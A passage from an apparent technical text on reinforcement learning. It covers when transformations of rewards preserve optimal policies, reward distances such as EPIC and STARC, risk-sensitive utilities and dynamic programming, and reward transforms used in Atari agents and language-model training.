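Suppose there are two states, and one action in the first earns a reward of 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to the second. All other rewards are 0. If the agent stays with probability p, swapping the 1 and the 0.5 changes the action's average reward from 0.5 + 0.5p to 1 − 0.5p. Both averages are positive, so the swap multiplies every policy's expected return by the same positive number. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same for every p.

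The swap is not a combination of scaling and shaping, because it changes the ranking of episodes that begin in the same state. If the agent takes one action and earns nothing afterwards, staying is originally better than moving but becomes worse after the swap.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which concerns an additive term that must preserve optimal policies for every reward function. The swap preserves them here because all the other rewards are 0. If a sure reward of 0.8 were also available, the swap could change the optimal choice.

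Skalse and Abate show that scaling and shaping are the only changes that preserve preferences over all lotteries of episodes from each state. This requirement is stronger and covers even lotteries that no policy could produce in any environment.

### The theorem on lotteries

In a given environment, the agent's preferences over lotteries of possible episodes determine the reward function up to positive scaling and shaping with equal potentials at all start states. Skalse and colleagues derive this from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which the preferences stay the same only if the return G changes to a + bG with b positive. Multiplying every reward by b and giving every start state the potential −a produces this change.

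The start states must have equal potentials because lotteries can compare episodes that begin in different states. Suppose an episode from one start state returns 4 and an episode from another returns 3. Giving the first start state a potential of 2 and the second a potential of 0 changes the returns to 2 and 3. The second episode now has the higher return, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

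Redistribution isn't allowed here because it changes the returns of individual episodes. With the original ticket, the agent prefers winning to losing, but if both states pay 5, it is indifferent between them. Preferences over lotteries of episodes therefore contain more information about the reward function than the ranking of policies does.

### What comparisons reveal about the reward

Error-free comparisons reveal only how episodes rank, which is not enough to find an optimal policy when chance is involved. How much they leave undetermined about the reward depends on the environment.

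Suppose an assessor can compare any two segments of behaviour by their return, including single steps and an empty segment with a return of 0. These comparisons reveal the order of the individual rewards and whether each is positive, negative or zero. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant never changes the comparisons. Any other transformation of the rewards that preserves them must be a strictly increasing function that maps 0 to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments only positive scaling preserves the comparisons, while in others every such function does.

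If rewards of 0, 4 and 10 each end the episode, replacing them with their square roots doesn't change how they compare. But if the agent can earn the 4 twice in a row and γ = 0.9, the square root reverses a comparison. The two 4s have a discounted total of 7.6, which is less than 10, while their square roots have a discounted total of 3.8, which is more than √10, or about 3.16. An assessor who compares these two segments can therefore tell the original rewards from their square roots. Comparing sums of rewards can reveal something about the gaps between rewards, even when each comparison gives only an order.

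Comparisons that contain mistakes can reveal more. In the Boltzmann model of mistakes described earlier, the log odds of preferring one segment to another equal the difference in their returns times a constant β. If β is known, enough comparisons of segments determine the reward for every possible move exactly. For example, if β = 1 and an assessor prefers a single step to an empty segment 73% of the time, the step's reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Comparisons of whole episodes alone determine the reward function up to shaping with equal potentials at all start states.

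These results require unlimited data and the right model of mistakes. Suppose the assessor instead picks the worse of two outcomes 10% of the time, however large the gap between them, so the mistakes contain no information about the gap's size. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann mistakes, and sees each pair of the outcomes 0, 4 and 10 equally often, will place the middle outcome halfway between the other two. An agent trained on the result would prefer a sure 4 to a 45% chance of 10, even though the gamble has a mean of 4.5.

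### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A learned reward function is rarely equivalent to the intended one, so designers need a way to measure how much the two differ. The plain numerical difference measures this poorly, so Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores positive scaling and shaping.

The first step removes any shaping. The designer chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, then draws two states, S and S′, and an action, A, independently. The adjusted reward is

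C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts R(s, A, S′), so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way through the term γR(s′, A, S′). The last term removes any remaining constant.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of moves. Positive scaling and constant shifts don't change this correlation. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

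A small distance doesn't guarantee the same choices. If the outcomes 0, 4 and 10 are weighted equally and compared with their square roots, without the first step, the correlation is about 0.965 and the Pearson distance only about 0.13. Yet, as before, taking square roots makes the agent prefer the sure 4 to gamble A.

Gleave and colleagues do prove a limit on the harm. Suppose an agent follows a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward function. The expected return it loses under the right one is at most

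16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the right rewards. K is at least 1, and is large if the chosen distribution gives too little weight to moves that the optimal policies make. For the outcomes 0, 4 and 10, the root mean square is about 6.2. With K = 1, γ = 0 and a distance of 0.13, the bound is about 13, which is more than the whole range of outcomes. The actual loss from taking the sure 4 is 1. A much smaller distance would be needed to guarantee the right choice.

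EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so designers can compute it without knowing them. However, it may evaluate a learned reward function on moves absent from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the function's values can be inaccurate on such moves. EPIC also counts redistribution as a difference between reward functions, even when the environment is known and redistribution can't affect the ranking of policies.

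Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that also ignore redistribution. Computing a STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Remove shaping and redistribution. One method is to choose a policy and replace the reward for each move with the action's advantage under that policy.
2. Divide the result by its overall size to remove differences in scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised reward functions.

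Suppose an agent chooses between gamble A and the sure 4, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The advantages are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for the sure 4. With square roots, they are about −0.21 and 0.21. After the second step the two sets are exact opposites, so the distance is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sure outcome were 1 instead of 4, the agent would prefer A with or without the square root, and the distance would be 0. The STARC distance for the same transformation therefore depends on the gambles the environment offers.

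A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. These bounds cover any change of policy that scores higher under the wrong reward function, whereas the EPIC bound covers only optimal policies. They show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on this broader loss. In their experiments, STARC distances could track the worst-case loss much more closely than EPIC did.

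STARC's drawback is that it depends on the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower limit on the loss in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions have no effect and the loss is always zero. Two rewards with a STARC distance of 0 can also lead to different choices if the environment changes. For example, the original ticket and the one that always pays 5 have a distance of 0 at even odds, but they lead to opposite choices if the chance of winning falls to 30%.

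## Nonlinear transformations of episode outcomes

Most examples of nonlinear functions so far involved a single choice. In longer tasks, such functions still make an agent cautious or daring, but they can also make its best action depend on how much reward it has already collected.

Suppose a designer gives the agent no reward during an episode and a reward of g(G) at the end, where G is the episode's original return and g is an increasing function. The agent then maximises E[g(G)], so g is its utility function over original returns, and the curvature of g determines the agent's risk attitude.

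G already includes any discounting, so the agent should not discount the final payment again. With γ = 0.9, a second discount would reduce the payment for a five-step episode to about 66% of its size but leave the payment for a one-step episode unchanged, which would favour short episodes.

### Scoring the expected result or the realised one

If an evaluator scores a single decision by applying g to its expected result, the score is g(E[X]), where X is the result, and any increasing g leaves the best choice unchanged. If the evaluator instead applies g to the actual result, the expected score is E[g(X)], and g can change the best choice. For example, when g is the square root, the agent takes the sure 4 instead of gamble A.

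An evaluator can also score a decision when only some of the uncertainty is resolved. For example, a signal might arrive halfway through gamble A and change the chance of winning from 50% to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The expected result is then 9 or 1, and the average of the two square roots is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same score as the sure 4. The more the evaluator learns about the result before applying the square root, the worse the gamble scores.

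Applying g to expected results is guaranteed to leave the best choice unchanged only when there is a single decision. If the evaluator scores several decisions separately and adds up the scores, a nonlinear g can change the best plan even when nothing is random. Suppose one plan earns 9 from the first decision and 0 from the second, while another earns 4 from each. The first plan has the higher total, 9 against 8, but if g is the square root, the first plan scores 3 and the second scores 4.

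### How past reward changes the best action

Suppose the agent maximises the expected square root of its total return, without discounting. If it has earned nothing so far, it takes the sure 4 over gamble A, because the sure 4 gives √4, or 2, while the gamble gives an average of about 1.58. If it has already earned 100, it takes the gamble, because the average of √110 and √100 is about 10.244, while the sure 4 gives √104, or about 10.198.

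The square root is almost straight between 100 and 110, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral over that range and prefers the gamble, which has the higher mean. It prefers the gamble whenever it has already earned more than 2.25. A guaranteed future reward of 100 has the same effect as 100 already earned.

This causes a problem for policies that depend only on the current state. Suppose an episode begins with a fair coin flip that gives the agent 0 or 100. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state and chooses between the sure 4 and gamble A.

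| Plan | Average square root of the return |
|---|---|
| Always take gamble A | 5.913 |
| Always take the sure 4 | 6.099 |
| Take the sure 4 after 0 and gamble A after 100 | 6.122 |

The best plan requires the agent to remember the result of the coin flip, so a policy that depends only on the current state can't follow that plan. Choosing at random between the two options would score no higher than always taking the sure 4.

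Adding a constant to every return before applying g has the same effect as reward the agent has already received, which is why shaping could change the choices of a square-root agent. If a designer adds 100 before taking square roots to keep the numbers positive, the agent takes gamble A from the start, whereas adding 100 after taking square roots would not change its choices.

### Adding the running total to the state

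The agent can find the best plan if its state includes the total reward so far. In 2014 Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, proved this for general increasing functions. Let Vₙ(s, y) be the highest expected utility the agent can achieve from state s with n steps left and a running total of y. Then

V₀(s, y) = g(y),

Vₙ(s, y) = max E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r(s, a))],

where the maximum is over actions a, and s′ is the next state. The function g appears only at the end, and before that the agent just updates its total and averages over chance. In the coin-flip example, the choice is worth 2 with a running total of 0 and 10.244 with a running total of 100. The value at the start is the average of these, 6.122.

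With discounting, the state needs a third component. A reward of 10 at the start adds 10 to the return, but the same reward ten steps later adds only about 3.5 if γ = 0.9. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz therefore add the current discount to the state. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ at each step.

The larger state makes learning harder. If each reward is a whole number from 0 to 10, an undiscounted episode of 100 steps can have 1,001 different totals, so a table of values may need up to 1,001 entries for every original state. If the rewards can be any real number, the agent must approximate the value function.

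Rewarding the agent only at the end also makes it hard to tell which actions helped. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that tried several leading algorithms on this kind of objective in hedging, where traders offset financial risks. Only direct policy search, which adjusts the policy without learning values, gave satisfactory results.

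Once the state includes the running total y, the designer can spread the transformed reward over the episode. The agent receives g(y + r) − g(y) at each step, and these amounts add up to g(G) − g(0). In the coin-flip example, an agent that wins 100 receives 10 immediately, and taking the sure 4 then adds another 0.198. Spreading the reward this way is potential-based shaping on the larger state, so it preserves the optimal policies.

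In some tasks the original state already contains the total. Bäuerle and Rieder consider a gambler who bets part of their capital on each of a series of games, wins or loses the amount staked, and wants to maximise the expected value of a power of the final capital. The best fraction to bet is the same in every game and for any amount of capital. With a 60% chance of winning, maximising the expected square root means betting about 38% of the capital each time. A risk-neutral gambler would bet everything in every game, which leaves only a 1% chance of having any money after nine games.

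### Why exponential utility ignores the past

Exponential utility is an exception because it doesn't require the agent to remember its total. A risk-averse agent with this utility minimises E[exp(−λG)], where λ is positive. If it has already earned y and will earn G′ from now on, then

exp(−λ(y + G′)) = exp(−λy) × exp(−λG′).

The first factor is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. With λ = 0.2, the sure 4 scores 0.449 and gamble A scores 0.568. Lower scores are better, so the agent takes the sure 4. If it had already earned 100, both scores would be smaller by a factor of e²⁰, and it would still take the sure 4.

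Howard and Matheson introduced this objective for Markov decision processes in 1972. Its Bellman equation multiplies where the usual one adds. If hₙ(s) is the lowest achievable score with n steps left, then h₀ = 1 and

hₙ(s) = min exp(−λr(s, a)) E[hₙ₋₁(s′)].

We can convert the score back to the original reward scale by taking its logarithm and dividing by −λ, which gives the certainty equivalent.

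Rosas and colleagues explain the exception by the translation invariance described earlier. An ordinary Bellman equation requires this property to separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. The only certainty equivalents that have it are those based on exponential utility, with the ordinary mean as the limit when λ approaches zero.

Exponential utility is still sensitive to the reward scale, because multiplying all rewards by k has the same effect as multiplying λ by k. With λ = 0.2, dividing the rewards by 10 raises gamble A's certainty equivalent from 2.83 to 4.75 on the original scale, so the agent takes it over the sure 4. With the square root, multiplying every return by k multiplies every score by √k, which doesn't affect the choice, but adding a constant to every return can change it. Among smooth increasing functions, only linear ones preserve the agent's choices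 under both changes.

### Discounting makes the policy change over time

With discounting, the optimal policy for an agent with exponential utility and risk aversion λ depends on the time step but not on the reward accumulated so far. After t steps, the remaining return is weighted by γᵗ, so the agent behaves as if its risk aversion were λγᵗ, which falls towards zero.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example from Jaquette (1976). Every second step, an agent with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 chooses between two gambles. One is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability at the time of the choice. The other is steadier, worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4, but the agent prefers the steadier gamble whenever its effective risk aversion is above about 0.456. The agent's effective risk aversion is 1 at the first choice and 0.25 at the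 second, so the best policy is to take the steadier gamble once and the riskier one after that. The table compares this policy with two that always choose the same gamble.

| Policy | Expected return | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Always the riskier gamble | 2.67 | 1.21 |
| Always the steadier gamble | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Steadier once, then riskier | 2.07 | 1.64 |

The agent may not stick to this plan. If it restarted its calculation at the second choice, with the time reset to zero, it would take the steadier gamble again. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

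Jaquette proved that if there are finitely many states, there is always an optimal policy that stops changing after some point. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) studies how stable the optimal policies and their values are in finite problems of this kind.

Another approach is to adjust for risk at every step instead of once for the whole return. The value of a state is then the immediate reward plus γ times the certainty equivalent of the next state's value. An optimal policy for this objective doesn't need to change over time, but it can differ from the best policy for the whole return. In Jaquette's example, the agent takes the steadier gamble every time, which gives a certainty equivalent of 1.53 for the whole return instead of 1.64.

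*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) presents two learning algorithms for the step-by-step version and proves that both converge. It illustrates the objective with an agent that can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk for a reward of 1. The risky action has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral values are 0.92 for the risky action and 0.83 for the safe one. With the paper's risk adjustment (θ = 0.1), the values are about −47.6 and 0, so the agent stays safe.

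Thoppe and colleagues also claim that their method finds the stationary policy with the best exponential utility for the whole discounted return. This appears to be wrong in general, because their recursion replaces the average of a quantity's γ-th power with the γ-th power of its average, and the two differ when the remaining return is uncertain. Their convergence results still hold for the step-by-step objective.

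### What backward planning can optimise

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the end of the task, keeping only the best action in each state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) considers tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and objectives that vary continuously with the distribution of returns. It shows that the only such objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly in every environment are the mean, exponential utility, and those that rank policies in the same way as one of these.

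The proof shows that two properties are necessary. The first is independence, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Without it, the best action in one state could depend on what happens in states the agent didn't reach. Together with continuity, independence implies that the objective is the expected value of some utility function. The second is that adding a constant to every return never reverses a preference. Otherwise, the best action could depend on past reward. As with shaping, only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy this.

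For example, CVaR has the second property but not the first. Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at the 50% level, which is the average of the worst half of its outcomes. Given only the choice between the sure 4 and gamble A, it prefers the sure 4, which scores 4 while the gamble scores 0. Now suppose a fair coin first decides whether the agent gets 20 or faces this choice. If it plans to take the sure 4, the worst half of its outcomes are all 4s, but if it plans to take the gamble, they are equal numbers of 0s and 10s, which average 5. The agent should therefore plan to take the gamble, but dynamic programming selects the sure 4 because it evaluates the choice separately from the coin flip.

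Distributional reinforcement learning has this limit too, even though it tracks the whole distribution of returns. Marthe and colleagues note that some distributional algorithms choose actions by CVaR or similar measures. These algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy for the measure they use, although in some experiments they learned faster or achieved a higher average return.

The theorem is compatible with Bäuerle and Rieder's method because the method adds the running total to the state, which creates a different decision process. The same approach works for CVaR, which we can write as an expected utility that depends on a number η, optimized over η. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz solve the problem with the enlarged state for each η and then choose the best η.

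### What rewards for single steps can't express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that no reward function on the original states and actions can reproduce a monotone transformation of the return unless the transformation is affine. They conclude that a designer cannot, in general, avoid the larger state by finding new rewards that give the same risk attitude.

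Suppose an agent can earn 4 at each of two steps, without discounting, so its return is 0, 4 or 8. The square roots of these returns are 0, 2 and about 2.83. To match the first two square roots, the new reward for earning the 4 must be 2 at either step. But earning both then gives 4 instead of 2.83. A concave function makes the second 4 worth less if the agent already has the first, and a reward that ignores the past can't capture this.

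The result depends on what we want the rewards to achieve. Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, suitable rewards always exist as long as that policy always chooses the same action in each state. The designer can reward only those actions. This requires knowing the best policy in advance, and training may still produce a different one. This approach also fails when the best plan depends on past reward, as in the coin-flip example.

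The limit also doesn't apply to a single choice, since the designer can set the reward for each option to its average square root.

### Curvature by choice or by accident

A curved function can still be a reasonable choice. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher mean. A company may have good reason to choose this way if a large loss would bankrupt it.

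Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, argue that expected return is often insufficient when rare outcomes could be catastrophic. They deliberately curve the reward at each step. For CVaR, their method replaces a reward r with

t − max(t − r, 0)/β,

where β is the fraction of worst outcomes that matter and t is a threshold the method learns. Rewards above t count only as t, and shortfalls below it count 1/β times as much. With β = 0.5 and t = 4, the sure 4 still counts as 4, while gamble A's prizes become 4 and −4, with an average of 0. For any fixed t, a standard algorithm can maximise the new rewards. This controls risk at individual steps, which may not be the same as controlling the risk of the total.

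Finance has a long tradition of penalising variance. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that a designer can, in principle, find the best trade-offs between mean and variance by maximising the expected value of G − bG² for different values of b. Subtracting 0.04 times the variance from the mean gives gamble A the same score as the sure 4, and so does using the expected value of G − bG² with b at about 0.029. With this b, the function is increasing and concave over the range of outcomes here, but it peaks at G = 17, and beyond that it would penalise the agent for earning more.

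Even a deliberate transformation of the total return ignores when rewards arrive, which may matter to the designer. Cacciamani and colleagues note that banks, for example, also care when profits and losses occur. They propose penalising each step's deviation from its own expected reward, so a completely predictable series of rewards carries no penalty, however uneven it is.

Risk aversion within each episode can also reduce the total reward over many episodes. Suppose an agent chooses between gamble A and a sure 4 in each of 1,000 separate episodes, and the designer cares only about the combined total. Taking the sure 4 every time gives 4,000. Taking the gamble every time gives 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 158, so it almost certainly gives more. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the reward in each episode still takes the sure 4 every time, and gets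 about 1,000 less on average. An agent that maximised the expected square root of the combined total would take the gamble.

The same objection applies if the returns already measure utility. If a designer has set the rewards so that a sure 4 is as good as a 40% chance of 10, the returns include the intended attitude to risk. Taking the square root adds risk aversion the designer did not intend.

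A designer who takes square roots only to keep large numbers manageable can easily make this mistake, because the transformation preserves the order of individual outcomes. One way to catch it in advance is to work out which gambles the transformed rewards make equally good. With the square root, the agent will give up a sure 4 only for at least a 63% chance of 10, and the designer can decide whether that is reasonable.

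## Why deterministic environments are an exception, and where the exception ends

A nonlinear function of the return affects an agent's choices by changing how it values gambles. In a deterministic environment, the start state and the actions determine the whole episode, so the agent faces a gamble only if it chooses actions at random. Randomizing can't improve on the best sequence of actions, so any strictly increasing function of the return leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

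### One return for each start state

If every episode begins in the same state, a policy that never randomises always produces the same episode and the same return G. The average of g(G) is then g(G) itself, which rises with G, so g preserves the whole ranking of these policies.

If there are several start states, let M(s₀) be the highest return available from start state s₀. The agent can see where it starts and respond to each state separately, so some policy achieves M(s₀) from all of them. No episode can return more than this, so every policy satisfies

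E[G] ≤ E[M(s₀)] and E[g(G)] ≤ E[g(M(s₀))].

A policy reaches either limit exactly when it is certain to get M(s₀) from every possible start state, so the same policies maximise both averages.

The argument also covers policies that randomise. From a given start state, such a policy produces a lottery over returns no higher than M(s₀). It reaches both limits if it randomises only between routes that return M(s₀), but any chance of a lower return leaves it short of both.

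An increasing function can still change the ranking of policies below the optimum. Suppose the agent can choose a sure 10, a sure 4 or a sure 0. Always choosing the 10 is optimal under every increasing function. But a policy that flips a coin between the 10 and the 0 has the same outcomes as gamble A. Its average return is 5, which is better than always choosing the 4, but its average square root is 1.58, which is worse than the 2 from always choosing the 4. This matters during training, when the agent's policy is still random and far from optimal.

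Transforming the return can also reverse the ranking of deterministic policies when there are several start states. One policy might return 9 from one start state and 0 from another, while a second policy returns 4 from both. If the two states are equally likely, the first policy has the higher average return (4.5 against 4) but the lower average square root of the return (1.5 against 2).

In a deterministic environment, the agent also doesn't need to remember how much reward it has collected. If it has collected y and can still earn G′, then g(y + G′) rises with G′ for every y, so the best remaining actions don't depend on y. A complete ranking of the episodes from each start state is also enough for an assessor to identify the best one, whereas Skalse and colleagues found that error-free comparisons of episodes are insufficient in random environments.

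### Learning transformed values

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) used this exception in an agent for Atari games. Large, variable learning targets can make a neural network's training unstable. Earlier agents dealt with this by limiting each reward to between −1 and 1, which can change the optimal policies. This agent left the rewards unchanged and shrank the action values with an increasing function h.

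Their network stores transformed values, written Q̃ here. The update, which they call a transformed Bellman operator, replaces each stored value with

E[h(R + γ max h⁻¹(Q̃(s′, a′)))].

It undoes h to recover the next state's value on the original scale. It then discounts that value, adds the reward, applies h again and averages over the possible outcomes.

The function they chose is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z,

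where sign(z) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. In the corridor from the section on shaping, with γ = 0.9, moving from square 3 into the goal is worth 10, so the network stores h(10), or about 2.42. To value the move from square 2 to square 3, the update turns 2.42 back into 10, discounts it to 9 and stores h(9), or about 2.25. In square 1, the exit has a stored value of 1.50 and moving right has one of 2.10, so the agent still moves right.

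Pohlen and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, repeated updates converge to h(Q\*), the transformed optimal action values. Each action has only one possible next state, so the update doesn't average over outcomes, and the h at the end of one update cancels with the h⁻¹ at the start of the next. After any number of updates, the stored values are therefore h applied to the result of the same number of ordinary Bellman updates, which converge to Q\*. Since h is increasing, the action with the highest stored value is also the best action. If h only multiplies by a positive constant, the result also holds in random environments.

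For other functions, they warned that the updates may not lead to h(Q\*) when the environment is random, but they proved that the updates still converge there if γ is small enough. For their h, the proof covers γ below 1/(0.51 × 100), or about 0.02, where 0.51 and 100 bound the slopes of h and its inverse. They trained with γ = 0.999, which the proof doesn't cover, and left the question for future work. The method still worked well in practice. In a test on six games, replacing the transformed update with the ordinary one made the agent significantly worse.

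### What the stored values mean when chance is involved

Suppose the updates do converge in a random environment. Undoing h on the final stored values gives action values on the original scale, which satisfy

Q(s, a) = h⁻¹(E[h(R + γ max Q(s′, a′))]).

The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. That next value is itself a certainty equivalent, so the risk adjustments are nested through to the end of the episode.

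Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) derive this equation in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* and show the error it introduces. A concave function makes the right-hand side lower than the ordinary average, and a convex one makes it higher. The size of the error depends on how uncertain each action's outcome is, so it can differ between actions and change which one looks best.

The function h is concave for positive numbers and convex for negative ones, so the errors go in opposite directions. Each of the four options in the table ends the episode.

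| Option | Mean | Average of h | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 45 | 45 | 6.23 | 45 |
| 100 or 0, even odds | 50 | 5.02 | 31.6 |
| Sure −45 | −45 | −6.23 | −45 |
| −100 or 0, even odds | −50 | −5.02 | −31.6 |

The agent is risk-averse over gains, taking the sure 45 over a gamble with a higher mean, and risk-seeking over losses, taking the gamble on −100 over a smaller sure loss. The 0.01z term limits the effect for very large returns. For an even chance of 1,000,000 or 0, the certainty equivalent is about 481,000, or 48% of the prize instead of 32%.

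Gains and losses here mean future rewards, because the updates don't depend on past reward. The nested objective therefore differs from maximising E[h(G)], as the earlier coin flip for 0 or 100 shows. After the flip, the agent chooses between gamble A and a sure 4. Their average h values are 1.21 and 1.28, so an agent using the nested objective takes the sure 4 even if it has just won 100. An agent that maximised E[h(G)] would take the gamble after winning 100, because the average h of its total return would be 10.34 with the gamble and 10.29 with the sure 4. An expected-return maximiser would take the gamble whether it had won 0 or 100.

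The distortion is avoidable. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, stored logarithms of values and found the same problem with random outcomes. They avoided it by averaging on the original scale first. Each time the agent sees an outcome, it moves its estimate a small fraction of the way towards that outcome on the original scale, then applies the logarithm and updates the stored value.

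The same method works with h. Suppose the agent's estimate for the gamble on 100 is 50, and each update moves the estimate 1% of the way towards the outcome, to either 50.5 or 49.5. Because h is almost straight between these two values, averaging after applying h adds little error. The estimate settles at about 49.9 instead of 31.6, and the remaining error disappears as the fraction shrinks to zero. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that their method converges to the correct transformed values in random environments, given suitable step sizes.

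### Where the exception ends

The proof assumes that g acts on the whole return, that the return depends only on the start state and the agent's choices, that a single policy can achieve the highest possible return from each start state, and that the objective has no other terms. If any of these assumptions fails, an increasing function can change the optimal policy.

Applying an increasing function to each step's reward can change which plan is best, even in a deterministic environment. In the earlier example, one plan earns 4 twice and another earns 9 once. The second plan is better under any increasing function of the total, but the first scores higher if we take the square root of each reward. With discounting, the ranking can change even when each plan earns only one reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 after five steps is worth 5.9 now, more than an immediate 4. If we take square roots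 first, the delayed reward is worth 1.87 and the immediate one 2. Pohlen and colleagues' update avoids this error because it adds and discounts rewards on their original scale.

Agents often explore by taking occasional random actions, which can make returns uncertain even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a narrow path returns 10, but the agent has a 10% chance of randomly stepping off it and getting 0. A wider path always returns 8.5. The narrow path has the higher average return, 9, but the average square root of its return is 2.85, less than the wider path's 2.92. Without exploration, the agent would take the narrow path under either objective.

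Exploration noise matters only if it affects the values the agent learns. Pohlen and colleagues ran 128 copies of their agent, which took random actions with probabilities between 0.1% and 10%, and *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) combined a transformed update with the same kind of exploration. A one-step update that uses the value of the best next action is unaffected, because it never averages over the random action the agent might take next. An algorithm that learns the value of the agent's actual, noisy behaviour does average over such actions.

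A deterministic environment can still present a gamble if part of its state is hidden from the agent. Suppose a box was filled before the episode began with either 10 or 0, with equal probability. Opening it involves no further chance, so the environment is deterministic. But the agent can't see inside when it chooses between the box and a sure 4, so it faces gamble A again, and the square root changes its choice. A video game that draws its "random" events from a hidden list creates the same problem.

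An agent may see the start state but be unable to respond to each one separately, perhaps because its network is too small. Suppose it must choose between a policy that returns 9 and 1 from two equally common start states and one that returns 4.5 from both. The first has the higher average return, 5 against 4.5, but the second has the higher average square root, 2.12 against 2. A more flexible agent would get 9 from the first state and 4.5 from the second, and would be optimal by both measures.

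When a regularised objective penalises departures from a reference policy, it is usually optimal to randomise, so the optimal policy depends on the size of the gaps between returns even in a deterministic environment. The table shows the optimal probabilities of choosing a guaranteed return of 10, 4 or 0 when the reference policy is uniform.

| Returns used | Penalty weight β | 10 | 4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
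| Original | 4 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Square roots | 4 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Square roots | 1.26 | 68% | 27% | 6% |

In the last row, β is low enough to restore the original odds of 10 against 0, but the 4 is still more likely than before. Adjusting the penalty can undo a change of scale, but not a change in the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards.

### Text generation

Language models generate text one token at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats this as an undiscounted Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token appended, as *From r to Q* (2024) also specifies, so the environment is deterministic. The model samples tokens randomly, but this randomness is part of the policy.

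When the reward comes only at the end, the return is the score of the finished response. If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, applying an increasing function to the scores leaves the best responses to each prompt unchanged, even if the function differs between prompts. The designer should apply the function only to the final score. If it were applied to every token's reward, a function that turns 0 into 1, such as the exponential, would give the model a reward of 1 for each token before the last and encourage longer responses.

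The guarantee applies to a model that can give a best response to every prompt. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so improving one answer may worsen another. Applying a nonlinear function to the reward can then change which trade-off is best, as with the limited policy above.

Training with a KL penalty makes the choice of function matter even for a perfectly flexible model, and some researchers use this deliberately. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies the function log σ(r) to a reward model's scores, where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). This function flattens as r increases, so improving an already good response adds little reward.

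The same paper points out that a reward model trained on comparisons of responses to the same prompt can contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which affects the optimal policy only if the designer applies a nonlinear function to the reward. Suppose two responses score 4 and 2, and β = 1. With the original scores, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 7.4. With log σ(r), it multiplies them by only 1.1. If the constant lowers both scores by 5, to −1 and −3, the first factor is still 7.4 but the second rises to 5.7. The designer therefore has to choose a reference score for each prompt before applying the function.

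A transformation can also prepare a model for the way developers will use it, such as generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that every such procedure has a transformed reward whose optimal policy under the KL penalty is also the best policy to use with that procedure. In general, the right transformation depends on the procedure, the scorer and the reference model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) similarly lets designers apply further functions to the method's scores to get the reward shape they want.

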